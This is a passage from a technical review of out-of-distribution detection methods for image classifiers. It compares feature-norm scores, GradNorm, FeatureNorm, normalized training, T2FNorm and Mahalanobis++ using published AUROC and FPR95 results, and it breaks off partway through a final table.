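Dividing by the count made almost no difference on pooled features and hurt slightly on ImageNet. This makes sense because few pooled entries are likely to be inactive, since the average over 49 positions is zero only if all 49 are zero. The two ImageNet rows use different ResNet-50s, which also seem to differ in training loss, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the layer. Park and colleagues list the need for a projection head as a limitation of their score.

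The large improvement on ImageNet is also weaker evidence for the norm than it appears. Park and colleagues tested the reciprocal of the count, 1/‖h‖₀, as a score alone. Its AUROC averages 0.915 over the same four OOD collections, and multiplying it by the norm adds less than 0.01, so the detector at this layer mostly measures how many units are inactive. The norm contributes more on ImageNet-O, a collection of images that classifiers tend to mistake for ImageNet classes, where the AUROC is 0.568 for the count alone and 0.697 for the combination. On CIFAR-10, where the norm already works well alone, both the norm and the count contribute.

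Novel images activated more units than known ones in the projection head, but Dietterich and Guyer found the opposite in their DenseNet. In a network like theirs, dividing the norm by the number of active units would shrink the gap between known and novel images.

Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, need more preparation. The one Park and colleagues tested ends with a layer normalization, which rescales each output vector and can cancel differences in length. They therefore added a projection head and trained it on ImageNet while keeping the rest of the network fixed. At the head's hidden layer, the L1 norm had an average AUROC of 0.638 and the negative-aware norm had 0.856. Scoring images by their distance to the nearest training images, without the extra head, gave an average AUROC of 0.859.

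### Why textures are hard for this score

The negative-aware norm performed better on average across the four OOD collections than every other detector Park and colleagues tested on the contrastive ResNet-50. On textures alone, it performed clearly worse than distance-based detectors.

| Detector | AUROC, average of four OOD sets | AUROC, textures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.869 | 0.849 |
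| Energy | 0.904 | 0.889 |
| Negative-aware norm | 0.923 | 0.881 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.902 | 0.955 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.903 | 0.942 |
| SSD | 0.910 | 0.970 |

The energy score is a smoothed version of the highest logit. SSD applies the Mahalanobis distance to clusters that it finds without class labels.

All three detectors that depend on the classifier's confidence, directly or through the norm, score below 0.90 on textures, while all three distance-based detectors score above 0.94. This fits the explanation that the classifier's overconfidence on inputs far from its training data also raises the norm. A length and a count also don't capture which units are active. A honeycomb pattern, for example, might strongly activate a few units in a combination that no training image produces. Its negative-aware norm would be high, and only a detector that compares the whole vector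 with training vectors would pick up the combination.

Combining the two approaches raised the average AUROC to 0.934. Park and colleagues divided the SSD distance by the negative-aware norm, so an image is scored as more unfamiliar if it is farther from the training data or has weaker activations. The negative-aware norm also did better than either distance method on a ResNet-50 trained without class labels, averaging 0.876 against 0.841 for the nearest-neighbor distance and 0.772 for SSD.

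### GradNorm as a norm times an output term

Guan and colleagues multiplied the mean activation by a score from the logits. GradNorm, which Huang, Geng and Li introduced in 2021, has the same structure, although the feature norm does not appear in its definition. It measures how strongly the last layer's weights would have to change to make the network's output uniform, and treats a large gradient as a sign that the image is familiar.

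Take a classifier with K classes and output probabilities p₁ to p_K. A loss that is smallest when all the probabilities are equal is

L = −(1/K) × (log p₁ + … + log p_K)

Its derivative with respect to the logit of class k is pₖ − 1/K. The weight that connects feature entry j to class k affects that logit in proportion to hⱼ, so the derivative with respect to this weight is (pₖ − 1/K) × hⱼ. GradNorm adds up the absolute values of these derivatives over all weights in the layer. Each is a product of a term that depends only on the class and a term that depends only on the feature entry, so the sum splits into two factors:

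GradNorm = ‖h‖₁ × (|p₁ − 1/K| + … + |p_K − 1/K|)

The score therefore requires no gradient computation. If the feature vector has an L1 norm of 6 and the output probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the output term is 0.66 and the score is 3.98.

The output term ranges from zero, when all classes are equally likely, to a maximum of 2 × (1 − 1/K), which is 1.998 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The term is almost constant across images that the network classifies with near certainty, so GradNorm ranks those images by their L1 norm. GradNorm differs from the plain norm mainly on uncertain images, whose scores it lowers.

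A longer feature vector also raises the GradNorm score in two ways: directly, and by making the probabilities more extreme. If the vector in the example doubles in length and the layer has no biases, the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 and the score rises to 12.8, more than three times its earlier value. A good GradNorm result is therefore partly due to the feature norm, so an experiment has to report results for the norm alone to show what the output term adds.

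### Measuring the norm at another block

At least one version of the norm does detect textures well. Yu and colleagues' FeatureNorm is the mean of the channels' L2 norms, measured on the full feature map before pooling. Its AUROC on textures was at least 0.95 for all three of their ImageNet networks.

They choose the block by comparing each training image x with a copy x̂ whose tiles they have shuffled. For each block B, a quantity called NormRatio averages the ratio of the two FeatureNorms over the N training images:

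NormRatio(B) = (1/N) × sum over images of FeatureNorm(x; B) / FeatureNorm(x̂; B)

The block with the highest NormRatio becomes the detector. Shuffled images stand in for real OOD images, which the experimenter doesn't have. Shuffling keeps the colors and most small details but breaks up the objects. A block that responds to edges should therefore react about equally to the original and shuffled images, giving a ratio near 1, while a block that responds to whole objects should react more to the original, giving a higher ratio.

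On CIFAR-10 networks, the procedure picked the second-to-last or third-to-last block, and it made the same choice in all five training runs. Yu and colleagues argue that the last block is overconfident, meaning it responds strongly even to unfamiliar images. But on ImageNet the procedure chose the last block for two of the three networks, so the preference for an earlier block doesn't hold generally. One weakness of NormRatio is that it uses training images. The labeling experiment described earlier showed that a network can have large norms for such images just because it has memorized them, and NormRatio can't distinguish this from real recognition of objects.

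The next table compares FeatureNorm with the best of the other detectors Yu and colleagues tested. None of these detectors changes how the network is trained. ODIN refines the maximum softmax probability, and ReAct clips unusually large activations before computing the energy.

| ID data | Network | AUROC, FeatureNorm | AUROC, best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.944 | 0.941 (energy) |
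| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28 | 0.973 | 0.920 (energy) |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 0.912 | 0.917 (energy) |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.916 | 0.930 (ReAct) |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.941 | 0.881 (energy) |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV3 | 0.903 | 0.893 (ODIN) |

The results behind these averages differ widely between OOD sets. With the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, FeatureNorm had an AUROC of 0.987 on photographs of house numbers but only 0.846 on Places, a collection of scenes, where the energy score reached 0.903. Yu and colleagues attribute the pattern to visual complexity. House numbers have few edges and little detail, so they activate the network weakly from the first blocks on. Scenes are about as complex as the CIFAR-10 images, so only the blocks that respond to objects can separate the two. Images more complex than the ID images can even have larger norms in the early blocks.

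FeatureNorm may therefore partly measure how busy a picture is. If so, a plain or blurry photograph of a familiar object would probably get a low score too. That would also explain why FeatureNorm does well on textures and house numbers but poorly on OOD images that closely resemble the training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a comparison by Haas, Yolland and Rabus lists its AUROC as 0.978 on house numbers but only 0.745 on CIFAR-100.

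Reordering the layers of a ResNet can also improve detection. Each block of a ResNet adds its output to its input. In the standard design, the added values have already passed through a ReLU, so Yu and colleagues argue that a block can only increase the activations, whatever the image shows. They trained a ResNet-18 with the layers reordered so that a block could also add negative values. The average AUROC rose from 0.944 to 0.959, and the AUROC on Places rose from 0.846 to 0.908.

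A hybrid method keeps the direction of the final feature vector but replaces its length with FeatureNorm from the selected block. With the standard ResNet-18, this raised the energy score's AUROC from 0.941 to 0.967, well above FeatureNorm alone, so the last layer's direction was still useful even where its length was not.

### What pooling removes

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows how pooling can hide a difference between ID and OOD images. It compares the activations of one channel in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 for one image of each kind. The ID image has a small region of very strong activation, while the OOD image has weak activation spread over the whole map. Both maps have a mean of 1.15, so average pooling gives the two images the same value in this channel, and no detector that starts from these pooled features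 can use the channel to distinguish them.

Their explanation is that a channel learns to detect a particular pattern. If the pattern is present, the channel responds strongly at that spot, and if it is absent, unfamiliar content may still cause faint activity in many places. The score compares the peak of each channel with its average, and then averages over the C channels:

S = (1/C) × sum over channels of ( max / (mean + ε) )²

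The constant ε prevents division by zero, and Wan and colleagues set it to 1. A channel with the activations (4, 0, 0, 0) contributes (4/2)² = 4, while one with (1, 1, 1, 1) contributes only (1/2)² = 0.25, although both have a mean of 1.

FeatureNorm would also separate these two channels, but it doubles when every activation doubles. Without ε, the ratio of peak to average would not change, since it depends on the shape of the activations and not their size. With ε at 1, the ratio still depends somewhat on size, and (8, 0, 0, 0) contributes 7.1 instead of 4. The score is therefore best understood as a complement to the norm.

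Wan and colleagues multiply their score by that of an existing detector. They raise the existing score to the power w and their own to the power 1 − w, choosing w by testing the combination on in-distribution images that they have corrupted with noise or blur. With a MobileNetV2 on ImageNet, the combination raised the energy score's average AUROC from 0.849 to 0.918. The gain was largest on textures (0.850 to 0.973) and smallest on Places (0.812 to 0.852). For ReAct, the combination slightly lowered the AUROC on Places, from 0.866 to 0.862.

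Since texture images often produce this kind of even, low-level activity, the results agree with those of Yu and colleagues. Both scores measure activations before pooling and do well on textures, which suggests that pooling, as well as overconfidence, contributes to the negative-aware norm's weakness on textures. However, the networks differ, and none of these experiments compared the scores on the same network.

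Transformers have no pooled map of this kind, so Wan and colleagues use the attention weights of a special token that collects information from all image patches for the classifier. These weights always have the same average, so the score reduces to the largest weight. Combining this score with the energy score on a vision transformer raised the average AUROC from 0.743 to 0.796.

### Training on unit-length features

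The scores so far require no change to training. *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2023) adds two lines of code to the network and trains it with them, to make the feature norm a better OOD score. The network divides the feature vector h by its L2 norm and passes the unit-length vector to the classification layer. After training, the norm of h before this division is the OOD score, and an image with a small norm counts as unfamiliar.

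Haas and colleagues reason from neural collapse, a state that classifiers approach in long training, to explain why the length becomes informative when it is hidden from the classifier. In neural collapse, the feature vectors of each class converge to a single point, and the points for different classes have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles. For vectors of bounded length, cross-entropy is lowest in exactly this arrangement. Ordinary training therefore pushes the norms of all training images toward the same value, and Haas and colleagues suspect that the network does this by giving almost any input about the same norm.

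In an ordinary ResNet-18, the average norms of CIFAR-10 images, house numbers, images with scrambled pixels and pure noise were roughly equal. After training with normalization, CIFAR-10 images had much larger norms than the others, and their norms also varied far more from image to image.

With normalization, the loss no longer depends on the length of h, so training stops pushing the norms to be equal. The gradient must also be at right angles to h. A step of size δ at right angles to a vector of length r produces a vector of length √(r² + δ²), which is always longer. For example, a step of 1 lengthens a vector from 10 to 10.05. Vectors that move more during training should therefore end up longer.

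Haas and colleagues checked this by sorting images into four groups by final norm, and the group with the largest norms had changed the most. They suggest that images with common features contribute to more of the weight updates, so the norm comes to reflect familiarity. This explanation is speculative, and they leave the causal analysis to future work. The geometric argument also treats h as if it moved freely, but training changes weights that all images share.

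| ID data | Network | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.778 → 0.974 | 0.810 → 0.887 | 93.7% → 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.858 → 0.986 | 0.777 → 0.904 | 93.8% → 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNeXt | 0.821 → 0.884 | 0.822 → 0.855 | 88.2% → 89.2% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.657 → 0.854 | 0.635 → 0.620 | 46.5% → 39.9% |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.685 → 0.859 | 0.662 → 0.648 | 52.5% → 49.1% |

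Each arrow leads from the result with ordinary training to the result with normalization, and both results use the norm as the score. In the first two rows, the ordinary networks trained for 350 passes through the data and the normalized ones for 60 or 100. When both versions of the ResNet-18 trained for 60 passes, normalization raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.656 to 0.974 and also improved accuracy.

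The gains are smaller for ConvNeXt, a newer design. For networks trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, normalization still helped detect house numbers but slightly hurt detection of CIFAR-100 images, and it lowered accuracy by up to 6.6 points. Haas and colleagues speculate that ordinary norms might be more useful when there are many classes, because neural collapse is less complete then. The TinyImageNet results don't support this, since ordinary norms did worse there than on CIFAR-10, but those networks also classified only about half of their images correctly.

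The norm detected OOD images less well in this table's ordinary networks than in the CIFAR-10 networks of Park and colleagues, who reported 0.924 for the L1 norm, possibly because their networks already scaled the final output to length one during training. Park and colleagues also trained for 800 passes and used different OOD sets.

### Restoring the length for other detectors

*T2FNorm*, by Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, uses nearly the same training but a different score. During training, it scales each feature vector to length 1/τ before the classification layer, with τ fixed at 0.1, so every vector has length 10. At test time, the network makes its prediction from the scaled vector. To compute the OOD score, the method instead divides the unscaled vector by τ and passes it through the classification layer. It then applies an existing detector, such as the maximum softmax probability,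 to the resulting logits, so the vector's length affects the score only through the logits.

One study measured the feature norms of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in three ways. LogitNorm, an earlier method, normalizes the logits instead of the features.

| Training | Average ID norm | Average OOD norm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.16 | 5.43 | 1.13 |
| LogitNorm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 2.83 |
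| T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.01 |

After division by τ, a typical ID vector has a length of 9 and a typical OOD vector has a length of 1.5. Suppose a network without biases has ten classes, and at length 9 the top logit is 8 higher than the others, which are all equal. The top probability is then 0.997. For a vector in the same direction with length 1.5, the lead shrinks to 1.33 and the top probability falls to 0.30.

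Normalized training made all norms smaller in Regmi and colleagues' experiments, whereas Haas and colleagues found that it made them larger. Haas and colleagues' argument that norms grow holds only without weight decay, which Regmi and colleagues used, and this may explain the difference. The two results are compatible because a detector depends on the gap between ID and OOD norms, not on their absolute size.

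The best evidence that feature length helps detect unfamiliar images comes from a test by Regmi and colleagues. They kept the trained ResNet-18 and the softmax score but normalized the features during scoring as well as during training. Average FPR95 rose from 19.7% to 48.7%. Nothing else had changed, so the loss must come from removing the length. This result applies to a network trained with T2FNorm, and an ordinary network with a ratio of 1.13 should lose much less.

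Averaged over three network designs, T2FNorm raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 0.909 to 0.962 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.771 to 0.837 on CIFAR-100. The gain for the energy score on CIFAR-100 was smaller, from 0.801 to 0.836. With DICE, a detector that keeps only the most important weights of the last layer, the AUROC of a DenseNet on CIFAR-100 barely changed, from 0.828 to 0.829. Accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of ordinary training in every setting. Neither the T2FNorm experiments nor those of Haas and colleagues included training on the full ImageNet collection, so the method's value for large classifiers is less certain.

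### Which changes keep the score zero-parameter

Most of these changes keep the score zero-parameter, but several of them add a choice or a computation that an experimenter should report.

| Change | Trained weights added | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Negative-aware norm | None if the network has a suitable layer | A projection head for the large gains |
| GradNorm | None | The classifier's output layer |
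| FeatureNorm with block selection | None | One pass over training images and their shuffled copies |
| Ratio of peak to average | None | The constant ε, and a tuned exponent w when combined with another detector |
| Training on unit-length features | None beyond the network itself | Training the network with normalization, and a value of τ for T2FNorm |

The negative-aware norm is no longer parameter-free on the vision transformer, where Park and colleagues had to train a projection head before they could compute it. With training on unit-length features, the length is still as simple to compute afterward, but the detector is no longer post-hoc, so it is of little use to someone who has to work with an already trained network.

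## The view that the norm should be removed before scoring

Training on unit-length features keeps the classifier from using a vector's length, so that the detector can use it afterward. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, recommend the reverse for networks that are already trained. They divide every feature vector by its length so that the detector uses only the direction. Their argument concerns the Mahalanobis distance, a detector that works very well on some large image classifiers and poorly on others that are just as accurate. They attribute the failures to the feature norm.

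### The class-conditional Mahalanobis detector

Lee and colleagues introduced this detector in 2018. To set it up, an experimenter runs the training images through the network and stores the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c. The next step is to subtract from each training vector the mean of its own class and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all these differences. The score of a new input is its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

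D(h) = min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ divides each squared deviation by the variance of the training data in that direction. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score where the variance is 4 and 16 where the variance is 0.25. Inputs with a large D count as OOD.

The detector has no trained weights and nothing to tune, but it needs class labels and many more stored statistics than a norm does. With 1,000 classes and 1,024 entries per vector, the class means and the covariance matrix contain about 1.5 million distinct numbers.

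The formula rests on two assumptions about the features:

- Within each class, the feature vectors follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution.
- All classes have the same covariance matrix, so their clouds of vectors have the same size and shape and differ only in position.

If both assumptions hold, a larger D means that the input is less probable under the class that fits it best. Müller and Hein tested both on trained networks, starting with what the first implies about length.

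### Why Gaussian vectors have nearly the same length

If the 1,024 entries of a vector are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the square of each entry has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. The squared norm is the sum of these squares, so it has a mean of 1,024 and a variance of 2,048, or a standard deviation of about 45. The norm is the square root of this sum, so it is about 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Nearly all such vectors therefore have norms between 30 and 34.

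This happens because large and small entries average out when there are many. With only two entries, the norm has a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.66, a relative spread of about 50% instead of 2%.

Müller and Hein prove a version for any Gaussian. If the class mean is μ and the covariance matrix has eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_d (the variances along its main directions), the squared norm has

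mean = λ₁ + … + λ_d + ‖μ‖²

variance = sum over i of (2λᵢ² + 4μᵢ²λᵢ)

where μᵢ is the component of μ along direction i. The norm is nearly constant if many directions contribute to the variance, but less so if a few directions dominate. The standard normal example is therefore too strict a yardstick for a real network, whose features vary much more in some directions than in others. A fairer comparison is with random vectors drawn from the Gaussians that the detector itself has fitted, which have the same means and covariance as the real features.

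### The norms of real classifiers

Müller and Hein made this comparison for SwinV2-B, a transformer with 1,024 feature entries that classifies 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly. The simulated norms varied little within each class, while the real norms had heavy tails, with extreme values far more common than under the Gaussians. The average real norm also differed much more from class to class than the average simulated norm.

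In a second test, they subtracted the class means from the training vectors and compared the distribution along three individual directions with a Gaussian. The tails were much heavier than a Gaussian's for SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B, another transformer, so the first assumption fails for these networks.

To check the second assumption, they rescaled the features so that the shared variance is the same in all directions, then measured how much the variance of each class differs from it in a random direction. The score is the average squared relative difference. SwinV2-B scored 0.26, so the variance of a class typically differs from the shared variance by about half (the square root of 0.26 is 0.51). DeiT3-B scored 0.24. A vision transformer on which the Mahalanobis distance was known to work well scored only 0.05.

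Differences in vector length between classes can produce differences in variance. If the vectors of one class are twice as long as those of another and equally spread out in angle, their variance is four times as large. Suppose the variances are 1 and 4 and the classes are equally common, so that the shared variance is 2.5. An image two standard deviations from its class mean then has a scaled squared distance of 4/2.5 = 1.6 in the first class and 16/2.5 = 6.4 in the second. The detector gives the second image a score four times as large, even though both images are equally typical of their class.

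### How short vectors pass as normal

On SwinV2-B, inputs with large norms consistently got large Mahalanobis distances and inputs with small norms got small ones, whether they were ID or OOD. To test the effect of norm alone, Müller and Hein multiplied the OOD feature vectors by a factor α and left the ID vectors unchanged. The OOD images came from NINCO, whose makers had checked its photographs for ImageNet objects. At α = 2, the detector flagged every OOD image. From about α = 0.5 down to α = 0, where all the OOD vectors are zero, it accepted every one.

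It may seem odd that a vector of zeros looks normal to a detector that measures distance from class means. A simple example shows how it can happen. Suppose the features have 1,024 entries, the shared covariance matrix is the identity, and the nearest class mean has a length of 20. An ID image deviates a little from its class mean in every direction, and these deviations add up to a score of about 1,024. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images is then about 1,100. The length of a typical ID vector is √(1,024 + 400) = 37.7. Now take an OOD vector at right angles to the class mean and change only its length:

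| Length of the OOD vector | Score D | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | Accepted |
| 18.9 | 756 | Accepted |
| 37.7 | 1,824 | Flagged |
| 75.5 | 6,096 | Flagged |

The OOD vector is easy to detect when it is as long as a typical ID vector. It scores lower than almost any real ID image when it is half that length, even though its direction is just as wrong. A short vector cannot deviate much in any direction, so it lacks the many small deviations that add up in every real ID image.

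This may also explain why the Mahalanobis distance often fails the 17 "unit tests" that Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein assembled in 2023. Each test is a set of synthetic images, such as plain colors or noise, that any detector should catch easily. Müller and Hein count a test as failed if the detector accepts at least 10% of its images at the usual 95% threshold. They suggest that images with so little variation activate the network weakly and therefore produce short feature vectors.

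| Network | Tests failed with the norm | Tests failed without it |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 5 of 17 | 0 |
| SwinV2-B | 10 of 17 | 0 |
| ViT-B with CLIP pretraining | 14 of 17 | 0 |

The remedy is less complete than it appears from these three networks. Of the 39 networks in the full results, 20 still failed at least one test after normalization, and one version of ConvNeXt-B went only from 16 failures to 15. The average number of failures across all 39 fell from 9.1 to 3.3, so short vectors probably account for much of the problem but not all of it.

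### Results of removing the norm

Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its L2 norm and otherwise leaves the detector as it was:

ĥ = h / ‖h‖₂

The experimenter also has to scale the training vectors to unit length and re-estimate the class means and covariance matrix from them. Otherwise the detector would compare unit-length test vectors with statistics estimated from much longer ones.

The normalized features fit both assumptions better. The tails moved closer to those of a normal distribution, and the variance score fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3-B. Scaling features to unit length is also consistent with the theory, since high-dimensional Gaussian vectors hardly vary in length.

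Normalization also spread false alarms more evenly over the classes. With the threshold set to reject 5% of ID images, the ordinary distance on SwinV2-B rejected images from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the normalized distance rejected images from 728. Müller and Hein compare these figures with an ideal of 1,000, but about 920 is a more realistic target, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class and rejecting 5% of them at random would miss some classes by chance.

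The next table gives FPR95 in percent for the Mahalanobis distance, first on NINCO and then averaged over the five OOD sets that Müller and Hein use. The last three networks are the ones whose five-set average got worse.

| Network | NINCO, norm kept | NINCO, norm removed | Five sets, norm kept | Five sets, norm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 58.2 | 31.3 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| DeiT3-B | 52.5 | 38.8 | 39.8 | 32.5 |
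| ConvNeXtV2-B | 30.3 | 22.4 | 25.0 | 21.0 |
| Average of 44 networks | 53.8 | 42.9 | 42.5 | 34.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 69.9 | 61.0 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ViT-B, augreg | 31.3 | 35.7 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| ViT-L, augreg | 24.2 | 28.9 | 21.0 | 23.9 |

Removing the norm helped 41 of the 44 networks. In one of them, a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Contrastive training of this kind compares only the directions of vectors, so it does little to constrain their length. Without this network, the average improvement would still be substantial, at about 6.6 points instead of 7.6.

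Mahalanobis++ was also the best of the 16 detectors on 30 of the 44 networks. The strongest earlier methods, ViM and the relative Mahalanobis distance, both averaged about 42%. ViM supplements the logits with a term for the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training data. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. Normalization lowered its average too, from 41.8% to 38.9%.

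Ignoring length does not produce these results by itself. Nearest-neighbor search on normalized features averaged 48.9%, well behind Mahalanobis++. On NINCO, another detector based purely or partly on angles beat Mahalanobis++ on only two of the 44 networks. The covariance matrix seems to contain a lot of useful information about which changes of direction are unusual, and differences in length had been distorting it.

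The method also helped on CIFAR-100, where average FPR95 over eight networks fell from 52.5% to 44.1%. Müller and Hein describe these gains as smaller than those on ImageNet, but the averages don't show this.

### The three exceptions

Two of the three networks that got worse are vision transformers trained with "augreg", a carefully tuned combination of data augmentation and regularization. Müller and Hein explain that the features of these two networks already satisfy the assumptions before normalization, so normalization has nothing to correct. The feature norms vary little, the features' tails are close to Gaussian, the class variances are similar, and the norms don't correlate with the Mahalanobis distance.

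Fine-tuning can undo this regularity. A third transformer, augreg2, started from the same pretrained weights as the base-size augreg network but used a different learning rate and augmentation during fine-tuning. It classifies ImageNet slightly better (85.1% against 84.5%), but its norms vary widely, and its FPR95 with the ordinary distance is 54.2%, compared with 25.7% for augreg. Normalization lowered augreg2's FPR95 to 38.2%. Müller and Hein don't know why augreg training produces such regular features.

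The explanation accounts for the lack of improvement, but not for an increase of two to three points. If the norm contained no information about whether an image was OOD, removing it from well-behaved features should make almost no difference. The small loss in performance suggests that the norm was helping a little on these networks.

Müller and Hein do not explain the ResNet-50's results, which depend on the kind of OOD image. Average FPR95 improved from 75.5% to 65.4% on the two near-OOD sets, which include NINCO, but worsened from 32.2% to 43.0% on the three far-OOD sets. AUROC over all five sets rose slightly, from 0.865 to 0.875, so a user who looked only at AUROC would miss that normalization let more OOD images through on average when the threshold was set to accept 95% of normal images.

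### Whether short vectors mean unfamiliar images

Müller and Hein dispute the general claim that unfamiliar images produce shorter feature vectors. They say that Park and colleagues observed this mostly in simple networks that had trained for a very long time. In the networks they examined themselves, natural OOD photographs such as those in NINCO often had larger norms than ImageNet images, while noise and other artificial images tended to have smaller ones. They conclude that detectors such as the negative-aware norm may need specially trained networks.

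Yet they also attribute the poor result on SwinV2-B to the many OOD images with fairly small norms. Both statements can be true if the norms of OOD images vary widely. Even when OOD vectors are longer on average than ID vectors, many may be short enough to be accepted as ID under the Mahalanobis distance.

The comparison also leaves open whether the norm is useful as a separate score, because none of its 16 detectors is the norm by itself. The experiments show that length hurts detection when it is part of a distance that treats long vectors as out-of-distribution and short ones as in-distribution, whatever their direction. T2FNorm also depends on length, but it uses specially trained networks and treats short vectors as out-of-distribution. Whether to remove the norm therefore depends on both the network and the detector. Length may also hurt the standardized norm, since it is a simplified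 Mahalanobis distance.

### Keeping part of the length

Keeping the norm and removing it are the two ends of a range. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, explore the values in between by dividing each vector by a power of its norm:

h_β = h / ‖h‖₂^β

The new vector has the same direction and a length of ‖h‖₂^(1 − β). Setting β = 0 leaves the features unchanged, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. For two vectors of length 20 and 40, β = 0.5 reduces the ratio of their lengths from 2 to 1.41, while β = −1 increases it to 4. When β is greater than 1, the shorter vector becomes the longer one.

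The best value of β for detection varied widely between networks and between OOD sets. For some it was negative, meaning that exaggerating the differences in length worked better than removing them. A user who doesn't know what OOD data to expect can't know the best value in advance, so Janiak and colleagues choose β from ID images alone, using two properties of the transformed features.

The first is the local dimension m, which estimates how many directions the data spread out in around a typical point. In a region of dimension m, the number of neighbors within a radius r grows roughly as r to the power m, so the distances to the 50 nearest neighbors give an estimate of m. The second is the slope s of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the within-class variances along the main directions, sorted from largest to smallest. A steep slope means that a few directions contain most of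 the variation within classes.

They compute m × |s| for values of β between −2 and 2 and pick the most pronounced turning point of the resulting curve, away from the ends of the range. This is a maximum for most networks and a minimum for some. Across different networks with unmodified features, a lower product went with better detection, which suggests that the rule should always look for a minimum. Janiak and colleagues reply that a pattern across networks need not hold when β changes within one network. That is true, but it leaves the rule supported mainly by its results.

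The next table gives those results as FPR95 in percent, averaged over the same five OOD sets. The relative distance is the version that subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian.

| Average of 12 networks | Norm kept (β = 0) | Norm removed (β = 1) | β chosen from ID data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 37.2 | 36.1 | 35.8 |

For the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, the chosen β beat both fixed settings on seven of the 12 networks. On the other five, it was at most 1.3 points behind the better one. Its main practical advantage may be avoiding the worse fixed setting. On a large vision transformer, for example, removing the norm raised FPR95 from 25.3% to 28.2%, and the chosen β kept it at 25.3%. On a transformer with CLIP pretraining, FPR95 was 33.5% with the norm, 27.8% without it, and 26.4% with the chosen β.

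These experiments partly confirm the case for removing the norm, since β = 1 was better than β = 0 on 10 of the 12 networks. But the average gain was only 1.2 points, compared with 7.6 for Müller and Hein's 44 networks. The size of the benefit depends on which networks are tested.

Janiak and colleagues also suggest why no single treatment of length works everywhere. Write δ for the difference between a feature vector and its nearest class mean. The Mahalanobis distance then splits exactly into two factors:

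D = ‖δ‖² × W

The factor W depends only on the direction of δ. It is high in directions where the training data vary little and low where they vary a lot. On ID images, W usually falls as the distance from the class mean grows, which keeps their scores closer together than either factor alone would suggest. Rescaling the vectors changes both factors, so it can weaken this effect in one network and strengthen it in another.

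### Independent comparisons

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested Mahalanobis++ as one of 22 detectors in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, and had no stake in its success. They compared detectors mainly by AUGRC, a measure of risk, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the FPR95 values above.

Their main experiments use classifiers for small photographs, such as those in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Removing the norm improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13, a convolutional network, and in 61% on fine-tuned vision transformers. But Mahalanobis++ was rarely among the best detectors in these experiments.

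The results on ImageNet were much more favorable. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested 47 pretrained networks on eight OOD sets, for a total of 376 combinations. Mahalanobis++ beat the ordinary Mahalanobis distance on 83% of them. It was the best detector on 34%, more than any other, while the ordinary distance was best on only 6%. These results from a separate group are good support for Müller and Hein's main claim, although the evidence overlaps somewhat because both groups took most of their networks from the same public library and the eight OOD sets include the five that Müller and Hein used.

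The second most successful detector on ImageNet was NCI, which was best on 17% of the combinations. It combines the norm of the feature vector with a measure of how well the vector's direction matches the classifier's weights. For 16 versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in how they were trained, NCI was the best single choice on the far-OOD sets. Removing the norm also made Müller and Hein's ResNet-50 worse at detecting these kinds of images. The norm may therefore still help with such networks, as long as it is a separate term and doesn't distort the distance.

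## The view that the norm is a floor for judging other detectors

Researchers can report the norm next to other detectors whether they want to use it or remove it, even if they don't expect it to perform best. A new detector may need a second trained network, a store of training vectors or several tuned settings, and its AUROC alone doesn't show whether these were necessary. If the norm of the feature vector does about as well, they probably weren't. The norm takes one line of code to compute, but comparisons sometimes leave it out, as Müller and Hein's did.

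### A simple norm against trained detectors

In *Position*, for example, Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared seven published anomaly detectors for sensor recordings with a few very simple scores, including the L2 norm of all the sensor readings at a given moment. This is a norm of the input, not of hidden activations, but it plays the same role. They first rescaled each sensor's readings so that the training values run from 0 to 1, which means the score relies on two stored numbers per sensor.

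The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught. SWaT and WADI are recordings from water systems, and SMD comes from computer servers.

| Detector | SWaT | WADI (127 sensors) | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.810 | 0.347 | 0.526 |
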